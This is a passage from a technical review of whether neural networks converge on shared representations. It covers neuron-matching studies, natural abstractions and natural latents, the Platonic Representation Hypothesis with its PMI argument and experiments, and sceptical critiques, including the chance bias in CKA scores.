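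A neuron in one network may have no good match in another even if both networks represent the same thing. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent human faces and another might use five, so a one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an unrelated partner. To allow for this, they predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons in the first layer, and 2.5 of the 256 in the second, was enough to predict each neuron fairly well. The two networks therefore seem to have small groups of neurons that carry the same information along different axes, like the neurons for fur and wheels in the earlier example. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the representations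 differed or their method had failed.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether individual neurons in two networks match more closely when the networks are larger. They made a classifier up to 32 times wider, and the correlation between the best-paired neurons hardly changed. Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones. Many sets of neurons can therefore work well, but most rotations of them work poorly. When the researchers randomly rotated a layer's activations, froze the layer and retrained the later ones, the network lost about as much accuracy as if the frozen layer had never been trained.

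### Matching groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, developed a more general test. They treat each neuron as a vector z that lists its activations over all the test photographs. A group of neurons spans a subspace, which contains every weighted sum of their vectors. Group X in one network and group Y in another match if each neuron's vector lies close to the subspace of the other group:

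$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_x,\mathrm{span}(z_Y)\big)\le \varepsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{dist}\big(z_y,\mathrm{span}(z_X)\big)\le \varepsilon\,\lVert z_y\rVert .$$

With ε = 0.5, group Y must account for at least 75% of the squared length of each vector in X, and X must do the same for each vector in Y. By this definition, the neurons for fur and wheels exactly match the neurons for their sum and difference, although no neuron in one group has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other.

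To find the largest match between two networks in a layer, one starts with all the neurons in both, removes any that the other network's remaining neurons cannot express, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The score is the share of neurons that remain. Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several architectures. The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks.

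Some layers near the input and the output scored higher, but the researchers think this has little to do with shared features. Layers near the output have to line up because both networks give mostly correct answers. Filters near the input have few weights, so their activations occupy a space with few dimensions, where overlap is easy. Even these layers had very few matches between small groups.

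Despite appearances, these results may be compatible with the findings that CKA can nearly always identify corresponding layers in networks with different seeds and that stitching such networks reduces accuracy only slightly. Linear CKA depends most on the directions in which activations vary most, whereas Wang and colleagues count every neuron equally. In their procedure, removing one neuron also shrinks the subspace available for expressing the others, which can lead to further removals. Two networks could thus share the few directions that matter most for the output and still have a score near zero. Wang and colleagues themselves ask whether their networks had learned different representations or their measure was a poor one.

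### Strong and weak universality

"Analogous" features could be identical or just of the same type. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong universality from weak. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, common principles govern what models learn, but each model implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The evidence from their small networks, trained on a mathematical task, favoured weak universality.

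A researcher who fully understands one network can look for the same features in a second if strong universality is true. If only weak universality is true, the researcher knows what kinds of solution to expect but still has to find out which one the second network uses.

The results of Li et al. and Wang et al. count against strong universality if features are single neurons. They provide less evidence about features that lie along other directions, and almost none about weak universality, because correlations between neurons can't show that two different features belong to the same family. Showing that requires first identifying the family, which usually means understanding the computation.

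### Information that survives at a distance

If universality holds in some form, the data and the task may both contribute to it, but many of its supporters argue more broadly that the world itself has a structure that any capable learner would pick up. The best-developed version of this argument comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he claims that, for most physical systems, a summary much simpler than the system contains all the information relevant far away from the system. He also claims that a wide variety of learners will use approximately the same summaries, and that these summaries are the high-level concepts people use.

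*Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Chan and Jenner, 2023), a detailed review of the idea, illustrates it with a mouse running from a cat. Noise washes out the effects of each hair's movement before they reach the mouse in any predictable form, but the cat's position and direction do affect the mouse. Any animal or program that had to deal with the cat would therefore track its position and direction and ignore the hairs, whatever its other goals.

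Noise quickly degrades information passed along a chain. Suppose each link has a 10% chance of reversing a yes-or-no fact. After n links, the correlation between the original and the copy is 0.8ⁿ. After ten links it is 0.11, and the copy is right only 55% of the time. Information survives a long chain only if the links pass it on almost perfectly, or if many parts of the system hold it at once. For example, one can estimate the speed of a turning gear from any small patch of the metal, but not the velocity of a single atom from a distant patch.

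The hypothesis also requires the summaries to be discrete. A learner could track the gear's rotational speed ω and its temperature T, or it could track a mixture such as 2ω + 3T, since information about the mixture also persists at a distance. If learners chose freely among the mixtures, they would have no concepts in common, even with the same information. According to the hypothesis, learners mostly settle on speed and temperature.

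### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which two learners must share a concept. A latent is a variable that a learner uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated portions of a gas. A latent Λ is natural if it satisfies

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

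The first condition, mediation, means that once we know Λ, knowing one part gives us no more information about the other. The second, redundancy, means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both. We can estimate it from either of two portions of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in one portion give us no more information about those in the other.

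Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Alice's latent, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

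Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her latent must be a function of each part separately, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version in which the conditions hold only approximately.

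Natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, tossed 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation, but neither batch reveals it exactly. Whether heads or tails came up more often is nearly redundant, because the two batches differ on this about 2% of the time if every bias is equally likely beforehand. But knowing which side came up more often doesn't satisfy mediation. A batch with 900 heads suggests that the next will also have about 900, which we couldn't predict from knowing only that most tosses were heads.

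### Objections to natural abstractions

One problem is that the definitions depend on how we divide the system into parts. Lang and colleagues describe two particles that are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. You can tell the side from either particle's position, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. You can tell the side from the centre of mass but not from the distance, so nothing is redundant in this description. The theory has no rule for choosing between the two descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on one.

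The theorems also cover what information a learner has, but not how it is encoded. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, that function could still be too hard to compute in practice, as with a good cipher. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information as a similarity score for a related reason. Olah and colleagues' version of universality is stronger in this respect because it includes circuits, and so covers computation as well as information.

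The assumption of identical predictions can't be relaxed very far. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* starts with two distributions over a pair of million-bit strings. In the first, the second string is a copy of the first, so the whole string is a natural latent. In the other, the strings are independent, so they share no information. Suppose Alice believes the first distribution but gives the other a one-in-a-million chance, while Bob believes the reverse. The KL divergence between their distributions is only about 20 bits, but Alice's approximate natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. The same problem applies to two networks with similar but not identical predictions, and it also undermined the theorems about the last layer.

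The most serious gap is between the theorems and real learners. Lang and colleagues point out that no theorem shows that training or evolution would make a learner adopt natural latents, or that the latents form a discrete set. Some earlier results hold only at infinite distance, though some information, such as a gear's speed, matters only nearby. The researchers also noted in 2023 that the project still lacked major empirical tests, almost two years after Wentworth announced it as a way of testing the hypothesis.

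One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* agrees that low-dimensional summaries are useful but doubts that each phenomenon has only one good summary, because rival scientific schools often describe the same phenomenon in different ways.

### What interpretability gains or loses

Olah and colleagues say that circuits research could continue if universality turned out to be false, but that the kind of research worth doing depends on whether it is true. They compare this to biology, where studying cells in general would have little point if every species had its own kinds of organelles and proteins, and biologists would concentrate on a few important species. If universality is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every network. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially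 important models and hope that these don't change every year.

Universality also affects whether small networks are worth studying. Researchers can fully reverse-engineer a small network, and Chughtai and colleagues note that the results would transfer to the largest models if universality held. If it doesn't hold, they recommend shifting effort to automated methods that work directly on the models people use. If only weak universality holds, researchers could find the family of solutions by studying a small network, but they would still have to check which one a large model had learned.

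Even if universal features exist, they may be hard to find. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network fits in more features by spreading them across shared neurons. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on interpretability, reports that extensive superposition in language models has made it much harder to find the larger structures that researchers saw in image networks. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to separate the features before comparing networks.

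For AI alignment, it matters whether the shared features include human concepts. Lang and colleagues argue that if they do, AI systems would have simple internal representations of many things people care about, and interpretability would be much more likely to succeed. If not, they suggest that researchers may need to work harder to make AI systems use human concepts. Agreement between networks is not enough to show that a feature is a human concept, since two networks could share a feature that no person has a word for. High-low frequency detectors were nearly such a case, because the researchers had no name for them until they found them.

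## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The universality hypothesis concerns the parts of networks, and most of its evidence comes from networks trained on photographs. In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a broader claim about whole representations in networks trained on different kinds of data. In a position paper, a conference format for arguing a point of view, they proposed that image networks, language models and other capable networks are converging on one shared statistical model of the world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

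The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the objects outside only by the shadows they cast on a wall. In the hypothesis, the world is Z and every data stream is a shadow of it. A camera turns Z into photographs, X, and a writer turns it into text, Y. An image network is trained only on X and a language model only on Y, but both X and Y come from Z. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the senior author, said that the two kinds of model align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

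Huh and colleagues use "statistical model of the world" to mean a representation of how likely events are to occur together. A network could have such a model without anything like an internal picture of a scene.

### How this goes beyond the Anna Karenina scenario

Bansal and colleagues reasoned that if all successful networks are alike inside, as in the Anna Karenina scenario, then networks trained in different ways should have interchangeable layers, and more data, more training or a larger network should give a better version of the same layers. Their stitching experiments on image classifiers mostly supported both predictions. For example, they trained a network only to tell animals from objects, and the first half of its layers could replace those of a network trained on all ten categories. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 photographs also improved one trained on 10,000. This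 was not guaranteed, because the better network might have learned features that the weaker one couldn't use. The way a network was trained made more difference in the later layers.

The scenario doesn't explain why the networks are alike. If every photograph of a ship in a collection had the same watermark, all good classifiers trained on that collection might have a watermark detector, and the best classifiers might have the most accurate one. What they shared would then be a quirk of the collection. The Platonic hypothesis adds that the shared representation reflects the world that produced the data.

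This extra claim needs different evidence. Quanta Magazine explains that networks trained on the same data could agree because they learned the same quirks of that data. Agreement between networks trained on different datasets is more persuasive, and agreement across different types of data is more persuasive still.

Agreement between pairs of networks also doesn't establish that all networks are converging on the same representation. Ziyin and Chuang point out that networks A and B could match each other, and C and D could match each other, while A and B represent the data quite differently from C and D. The average agreement score could therefore rise even if different groups of networks were converging on different representations.

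In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish two readings of the hypothesis. On the modest reading, networks share a statistical model of whatever generates their data. On the stronger reading, they are recovering the structure of reality itself. Landau and Keren object only to the step from the evidence to the stronger reading. Their main argument uses a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when a dog is present, but also when a horse is present in poor light, correlation alone can't determine whether it represents dogs or dogs-and-badly-lit-horses. Comparing the similarity matrices of two networks doesn't help, because both could have the same ambiguous state.

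Huh and colleagues encourage the stronger reading by citing convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer to the truth, but their mathematical argument assumes only the modest reading. They allow that an "event" could be just a label that links observations, with no physical meaning.

### Three pressures towards convergence

Training looks for the function f that does best on an objective of roughly this form:

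$$f^* = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\; \mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L(f,x)\big] + \mathcal R(f).$$

Here 𝓕 is the set of functions the network can compute, 𝓛 is the error on an example x, and 𝓡 is a preference for simple functions, which may be explicit or a by-product of training. Huh and colleagues argue that three things push networks towards convergence: more data and tasks, which constrain the error term; larger networks, which have a larger 𝓕; and the preference for simplicity in 𝓡.

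One argument for convergence is that fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few. This is nearly true by definition, since adding a task can only rule representations out. Huh and colleagues note that the argument resembles Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle. They also argue that modern training includes many tasks, since predicting the next word of any text requires many different skills.

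However, adding tasks can narrow the set of solutions without leaving only one. Suppose a network represents a crow, a swan, a lump of coal and a snowball. If it only has to tell living things from nonliving ones, it can put the crow and the swan at the same point. It can't do that if it also has to tell black from white, but more than one arrangement is still possible. Network A might separate living from nonliving by a distance of 10 and black from white by a distance of 1, while network B does the reverse. Both can do both tasks with a linear readout, but the crow's nearest neighbour is the swan in A and the coal in B, and the other three things also have different nearest neighbours in the two networks.

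The tasks in this example determine what information the networks represent, but not the geometry of their representations. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for agents with a memory. Agents that do almost as well as possible on the same family of decisions must remember the distinctions that matter for those decisions. If their memories contain no superfluous distinctions, each memory is an invertible recoding of the other. Networks A and B are also invertible recodings of each other, yet every input has different neighbours in A than in B.

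An image network and a language model each have a shrinking set of solutions, but the two sets needn't shrink towards the same solution. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish their own theory, which covers two solutions to the same task, from the Platonic hypothesis, which covers different tasks set in the same world. They expect much weaker agreement between solutions to different tasks and describe the evidence for it as mostly empirical so far.

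A small network may be unable to compute the best representation, and two small networks may learn different approximations of it. Larger networks are more likely to be able to compute it. This argument assumes that a single best representation exists. Greater capacity could also make networks diverge, because a larger set of functions contains more bad and idiosyncratic solutions.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained image classifiers of different sizes from several random seeds. In the smaller networks, corresponding layers were similar across seeds. Very wide or deep networks developed a long run of layers with nearly identical representations, which the researchers call a block structure. The block's representation differed from network to network, though layers outside it still agreed to some extent. But Huh and colleagues'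 hypothesis assumes enough data and good optimisation, and the largest of these networks may have had more capacity than their data could fill. Capacity therefore makes it possible for networks to reach a common solution, but another factor is needed for them to converge on it.

Large networks could fit their data in very complicated ways but usually find simpler solutions. Some of this preference for simplicity comes from explicit penalties such as weight decay, and some seems to arise in training even without them. Huh and colleagues suggest that the preference gets stronger as networks get larger. Of the three pressures towards convergence, only this one could select one solution from many that perform equally well.

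Whether a preference for simplicity leads networks to the same representations depends on what has to be simple. In the linear networks that Ziyin and Chuang analysed, every optimal solution computes the same function, so a preference for simple functions doesn't favour one solution over another, and weight decay can break the agreement between representations that training noise produces. Image networks and language models also have different architectures, and what is simple for one might be complicated for the other.

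*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to split information about one thing into redundant pieces and tangle those pieces up with unrelated behaviours. The paper lists Huh and colleagues among those who believe that scale improves representations.

The three pressures are more convincing together than separately. Training on many tasks could leave only a few possible solutions, enough capacity could let networks find them, and a shared bias toward simplicity could lead every network to the same one. Nobody has shown that real networks meet all these conditions, so the pressures make convergence plausible but do not guarantee it.

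### A world where every modality gives the same answer

The mathematical argument describes what the networks would converge to. Huh and colleagues model the world as a sequence of discrete events, z₁ to z_T, drawn from an unknown distribution. A network receives only observations of these events, such as photographs. They assume the observation function is one-to-one, so each event has exactly one photograph, which no other event shares.

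They then count how often two observations occur close together in time:

$$P_{\text{coor}}(x_a,x_b)\;\propto\sum_{|t-t'|\le T_{\text{window}}} P(X_t=x_a,\;X_{t'}=x_b).$$

The learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns by telling real pairs from random ones. A real pair is two observations from the same window, and a random pair is two observations drawn independently. The network f turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the dot product of two lists serves as its verdict on whether the pair is real. If a share p of the training pairs are real, the best possible verdict is the logarithm of the odds:

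$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{p\,P_{\text{coor}}(x_a,x_b)}{(1-p)\,P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}=\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)+\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is the word2vec result again, pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant.

One difference matters a lot for convergence. Word2vec's two tables of vectors left the distances between words open, but here the same function f produces both lists in a pair, so the dot products fix the distances as well:

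$$\lVert f(x_a)-f(x_b)\rVert^2=\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_a)+\mathrm{PMI}(x_b,x_b)-2\,\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b).$$

Because the constant cancels out, the representations of two learners that reach this optimum can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift, so the neighbour score, RSA and CKA between them would all be 1.

So far, the argument covers only one modality, and it has not used the one-to-one assumption. A contrastive learner of photographs ends up with the PMI of photographs even if many events look the same. The assumption comes in at the next step, which replaces observations with events:

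$$P_{\text{coor}}(x_a,x_b)=P_{\text{coor}}(z_a,z_b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b).$$

If photographs and text descriptions each correspond one-to-one with events, the probability of a pair of photographs or a pair of descriptions equals the probability of the corresponding pair of events. A model trained on the photographs and a model trained on the descriptions then both learn the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the events, so they represent the same distances between events even though neither was trained on the other's data.

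### What happens when one word covers two things

The word "bat" shows how the step fails. Suppose a world has four equally common events: a flying bat, a cricket bat, a cave and a cricket ground. Each event pairs with itself with probability 0.14. The flying bat pairs with the cave, and the cricket bat with the cricket ground, with probability 0.09 in each order. Every other ordered pair has probability 0.01.

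For the photographs, the PMI of a flying bat and a cave is log(0.09/0.0625) = 0.36, and that of a cricket bat and a cave is log(0.01/0.0625) = −1.83. A text with separate words for the two kinds of bat, as German has, would give the same values. In a text that uses "bat" for both, the two probabilities add up. "Bat" and "cave" occur together with probability 0.10 against 0.125 by chance, so their PMI is −0.22. The formula for distances then gives:

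| Distance between | Photographs | Text with two words | Text with one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying bat and cave | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| Cricket bat and cave | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.20 |

The learner with one word has found the exact statistics of its text, but they differ from those of the photographs. More data or a larger network wouldn't remove the difference. Real language models do better because they read "bat" in a sentence, which usually makes clear which kind it is. But a sentence still leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

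The step also requires both learners to observe the same events at the same rates, but people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. For example, Wikipedia's heavy coverage of the World Wars put kinks in the curve of years.

Even with one-to-one observations, the PMI values might not correspond to any arrangement of points. If two events occurred together often enough relative to how often each recurred, the formula would give a negative squared distance. Huh and colleagues proved that an exact arrangement exists if the world is smooth enough. Their condition requires that no two different events occur together more often than by chance, which excludes most interesting worlds, including the one with the bats. The bat world has an exact arrangement anyway, so the condition is stricter than necessary. They call it somewhat strict and say approximate convergence probably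 needs less.

The result also covers only pairs of events and only contrastive learners, whereas the language models Huh and colleagues tested predict the next token. Huh and colleagues present PMI as one concrete candidate for the shared representation. Bangachev and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no consensus on what networks converge to.

Newer proofs cover other learners but keep the central assumption. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) analyzes networks that learn by predicting the representation of one observation from that of a related one, with an extra loss term that stops all representations from collapsing to the same point. In its model, the world is a finite set of states, and every modality must render different states differently. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem about linear networks, first published in *Neural Thermodynamics*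 (2025), requires the two networks' inputs to be related by an invertible matrix, which is nearly the same assumption.

### Comparing 78 image networks

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks with each other. They tested each network on 19 classification tasks it had not been trained on, by fitting a linear probe to its activations. They counted a task as solved if the network reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the networks by the number of tasks solved and measured agreement within each group, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours on 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of pictures of places.

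Networks that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while those of weaker networks varied widely. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" summarizes this by adapting Tolstoy, saying that strong models are all alike and each weak model is weak in its own way.

However, the design does not separate the effect of competence from that of training data. Sixty of the 78 networks were ResNets trained with contrastive objectives, and they differed mainly in their training images, which included many synthetic collections. A network trained only on artificial patterns would probably both perform badly on photographs and represent them oddly. Part of the trend could therefore arise because networks trained on natural photographs represent such photographs similarly, which is a weaker result than convergence through competence.

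### Comparing images with captions

The experiment that drew the most attention compared image networks with language models. It took 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia, and compared each picture's neighbours in an image network's representation with its caption's neighbours in a language model's. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The image networks were trained in several ways, including classifying photographs, filling in hidden patches and, in the case of CLIP, matching pictures to captions.

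To score each pair of networks, the researchers averaged each language model layer's activations over all the words of the caption, because the last word's activations alone gave no strong signal. They trimmed extreme activations, compared layers of the language model with layers of the image network, and kept the highest score for each pair.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image networks also matched the language models more closely. CLIP scored highest, as one would expect of a network that learned from captions, and its score fell after further training to classify photographs. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, one of the image networks, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. That correlation is hard to interpret because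 larger language models tend to be better at most tasks.

The highest agreement was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Random matching would give about 0.1 shared neighbours (10 × 10/1,023), so the agreement is far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference left to explain.

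Keeping only the highest score among all pairs of layers favours large networks, because they have more layers and therefore more chances of a good match. A language model with 32 layers and an image network with 24 have 768 pairs of layers to compare. Gröger and colleagues later re-analysed comparisons of this kind in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), correcting for the size of the networks and the choice of layers.

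The evidence also falls short of the PMI argument, which predicts that if networks share a common PMI matrix, all distances between inputs should match across them. The trend toward agreement was weak under CKA, which counts every pair of inputs. When the researchers restricted CKA to nearest neighbours, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. The networks' representations thus grew more alike in which inputs are close together, with much less sign of agreement in how far apart the other inputs are.

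### Colours and longer captions

Two smaller experiments tested the reasoning more directly. Abdou and colleagues had found in 2021 that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive colours. Huh and colleagues repeated this with 20 colour words, putting each into short sentences such as "This color is red" and measuring the distances between the resulting representations. For images, they took 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from small photographs and calculated the PMI of their colours without using a network.

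They then found the three-dimensional layout that best fitted each set of distances and rotated it to match a standard map of perceived colour. The layouts from text and from pixels looked roughly like the map and like each other. This supports the PMI argument well, because the statistics alone produced the arrangement on the image side. But the layouts were compared by eye, and colour is a favourable case because a colour word and a patch of colour carry nearly the same information, which is far from true of most words and pictures.

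The other experiment tested the one-to-one assumption. If captions agree poorly with pictures because they leave things out, longer captions should agree better. The researchers took photographs with very detailed descriptions, had a language model shorten each description to several lengths, and measured how well each version agreed with the image networks. Agreement rose with caption length. This fits the assumption, but a longer text also gives a language model more to average over, which could make its representation steadier regardless of the text's content. Adding words unrelated to the picture would have distinguished between the two explanations.

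### Predictions and limits

If the hypothesis is right, images should help train language models and text should help train image models, because both are evidence about the same world. Huh and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that training on images improved a language model's results on text. They also suggest that language models should make fewer false statements as they are scaled up, provided that the training data are varied and lose little information. They compare image and language models to people born blind who gain sight. These people can't immediately recognise by eye the shapes they know by touch, but they quickly learn to.

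The researchers acknowledge that networks with access to different information can't end up with the same representation. Language may be unable to convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, for example, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which agreement can rise only as far as the information that the two data streams share. They say this cap might or might not matter in practice, and note that CLIP is very good at purely visual tasks even though it captures only what pictures and captions have in common. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) identifies this as a question that the original work left unanswered.

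Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four researchers, thinks they are wrong. Efros told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain similar information by design, whereas most of what we encounter is hard to translate, which is why people go to art museums instead of reading the catalogue. Isola replies that scientists look for what is universal, so cases of agreement explain more than cases of disagreement. That is a reasonable way to choose research topics, but it doesn't help estimate how much networks agree overall.

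The argument also applies only to systems that have to do many things. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share very little, and for a narrow job, a shortcut that ignores most of reality may work better than a model of it. Huh and colleagues also note that they had not seen the same convergence in every field. Robotics, for example, had no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the amount of data available.

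*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also acknowledges that the convergence could come from how people build the networks. AI researchers often try to reproduce human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. Both habits could make networks resemble each other even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The agreement would then be real, but it would come from engineers' shared preferences rather than from the world.

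## The sceptics' view that agreement comes from shared origins and analysis choices

Huh and colleagues accept that engineers' shared habits could make networks alike. Sceptics go much further and argue that large models resemble each other mainly because people build them from the same materials. Sceptics also question how agreement is measured, because some scores reported as agreement would also appear between networks with nothing in common, and some tests are too easy to pass.

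### Shared data, designs and recipes

Large language models learn from heavily overlapping text. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, and developers usually add Wikipedia, books and computer code. Huh and colleagues compared three families of language models with image networks. Two of them, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, had nearly the same training data, because OpenLLaMA's developers used an open reconstruction of LLaMA's dataset. The third, BLOOM, covers many more languages, but part of its training text also comes from Common Crawl.

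Although the models do vastly different tasks, their architectures also have many similarities, as MIT EECS, Isola's own department, acknowledges in *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*. Landau and Keren add that developers train most of them with self-supervised objectives, which take the training target from the data itself, such as the next word or a hidden patch of an image.

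A trained network depends on its data, architecture, objective and random seed. If two networks have nearly the same data, architecture and objective, agreement between them mostly shows that the seed matters little. The growth of agreement with capability doesn't rule out shared training conditions as the cause, because better models also learn the quirks of their data more accurately, like the watermark in the earlier example. Gemma's odd grouping of years could likewise recur in any model with a similar tokenizer. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with a much weaker claim than the Platonic one, namely that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

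Both accounts explain why today's models agree, so it is hard to distinguish between them by studying those models. The derivations from word counts don't settle the question either, because they show that statistics shape a representation but not whether those statistics reflect the world or the web. Representations contain structure of both kinds, such as the order of the months, which comes from the world, and the kinks in the curve of years, which come from Wikipedia.

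### What each account predicts when the data differ

The accounts separate when two models have no training data in common.

| Two capable models learn from | If they converge on the world | If they agree because of shared origins |
|---|---|---|
| The same text, with different seeds | High agreement | High agreement |
| Different pages from one web crawl | High agreement | High agreement, since the pages have the same biases |
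| Text from unrelated sources | High agreement that rises with capability | Agreement only on what the sources share |
| Photographs and text | Agreement that rises with capability, up to the information both contain | Little agreement, unless people shaped both datasets in similar ways |

Removing duplicate documents is therefore not a strong test, because two halves of a web crawl can have no page in common and still contain the same proportions of recipes, news and product reviews. A better test uses sources with different mixes of content, or different types of data.

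The agreement between image networks and language models is the hardest result for the shared-origin argument to explain, because pixels and words don't overlap. Sceptics can reply that people chose which scenes to photograph and which facts to write down. Some image networks also learned from words, since CLIP trained on captions and the ImageNet-21K labels used to train others come from a dictionary of English nouns. But DINOv2 learned from photographs without labels or captions, and the nearest neighbours in its representations still partly matched those of language models. Shared words can't explain that match, although shared human interests might. Experiments that deliberately vary the training data are better evidence than these comparisons between finished models.

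### Why unrelated layers score above zero

The measurement argument begins with a fact about random numbers. Suppose two layers have nothing to do with each other. X is a table of n inputs by d_x neurons, filled with random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y is an independent table with d_y neurons. After centring the columns, the covariance between neuron j of X and neuron k of Y is

$$C_{jk}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_{ij}\,y_{ik}.$$

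Its average over many random tables is zero, but in any one table it is slightly above or below zero. For a given column of X, the variance of the sum is the sum of the squared entries of that column, which is n − 1 on average. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives

$$\mathbb E\big[C_{jk}^2\big]=\frac{n-1}{(n-1)^2}=\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, a typical chance covariance is about 0.03. This looks harmless, but CKA adds up the squares, which can't cancel each other out, over every pair of neurons:

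$$\mathbb E\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1}.$$

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves this formula and calls the resulting bias the width confounder. The total is about 16 for two layers of 128 neurons each, which have 16,384 neuron pairs, and about 16,400 for two layers of 4,096 neurons each, which have nearly 17 million pairs.

CKA then divides by the size of each layer's covariances with itself. For normally distributed numbers, each of the d variances in a layer has an expected square of 1 + 2/(n − 1), and each of the d(d − 1) covariances between different neurons has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). These add up to d(n + d)/(n − 1). If both layers have width d, then

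$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d(n+d)/(n-1)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Without the centring step, the result is d/(n + d + 1), which is almost the same. The neighbour score has a much lower baseline. If two layers are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in the first layer has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among that input's k neighbours in the second, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1), regardless of the layers' width.

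| Neurons per layer | CKA by chance, 1,024 inputs | CKA by chance, 10,000 inputs | Neighbour score by chance, 1,024 inputs, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

In a space with many more dimensions than inputs, random vectors are almost all nearly at right angles to each other. Each layer's similarity matrix then has large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere. Two such matrices look alike, so their CKA is high even though neither contains information about the inputs.

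The bias can also imitate convergence. For layers of different widths, the same steps give

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d_x}{n+d_x}\cdot\frac{d_y}{n+d_y}}.$$

If an image network's layer has 1,024 neurons and a language model's layer grows from 1,024 to 8,192, the CKA expected by chance on 1,024 inputs rises from 0.50 to 0.67. CKA would therefore increase with model size even if the representations were unrelated. Kornblith and colleagues reported that the CKA between separately trained classifiers approached 1 as the networks got wider, and interpreting such a trend requires the chance score at each width.

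The figure of 0.80 is close to a worst case, however, because real neurons are strongly correlated. What counts is a layer's effective dimension, which researchers often estimate with the participation ratio

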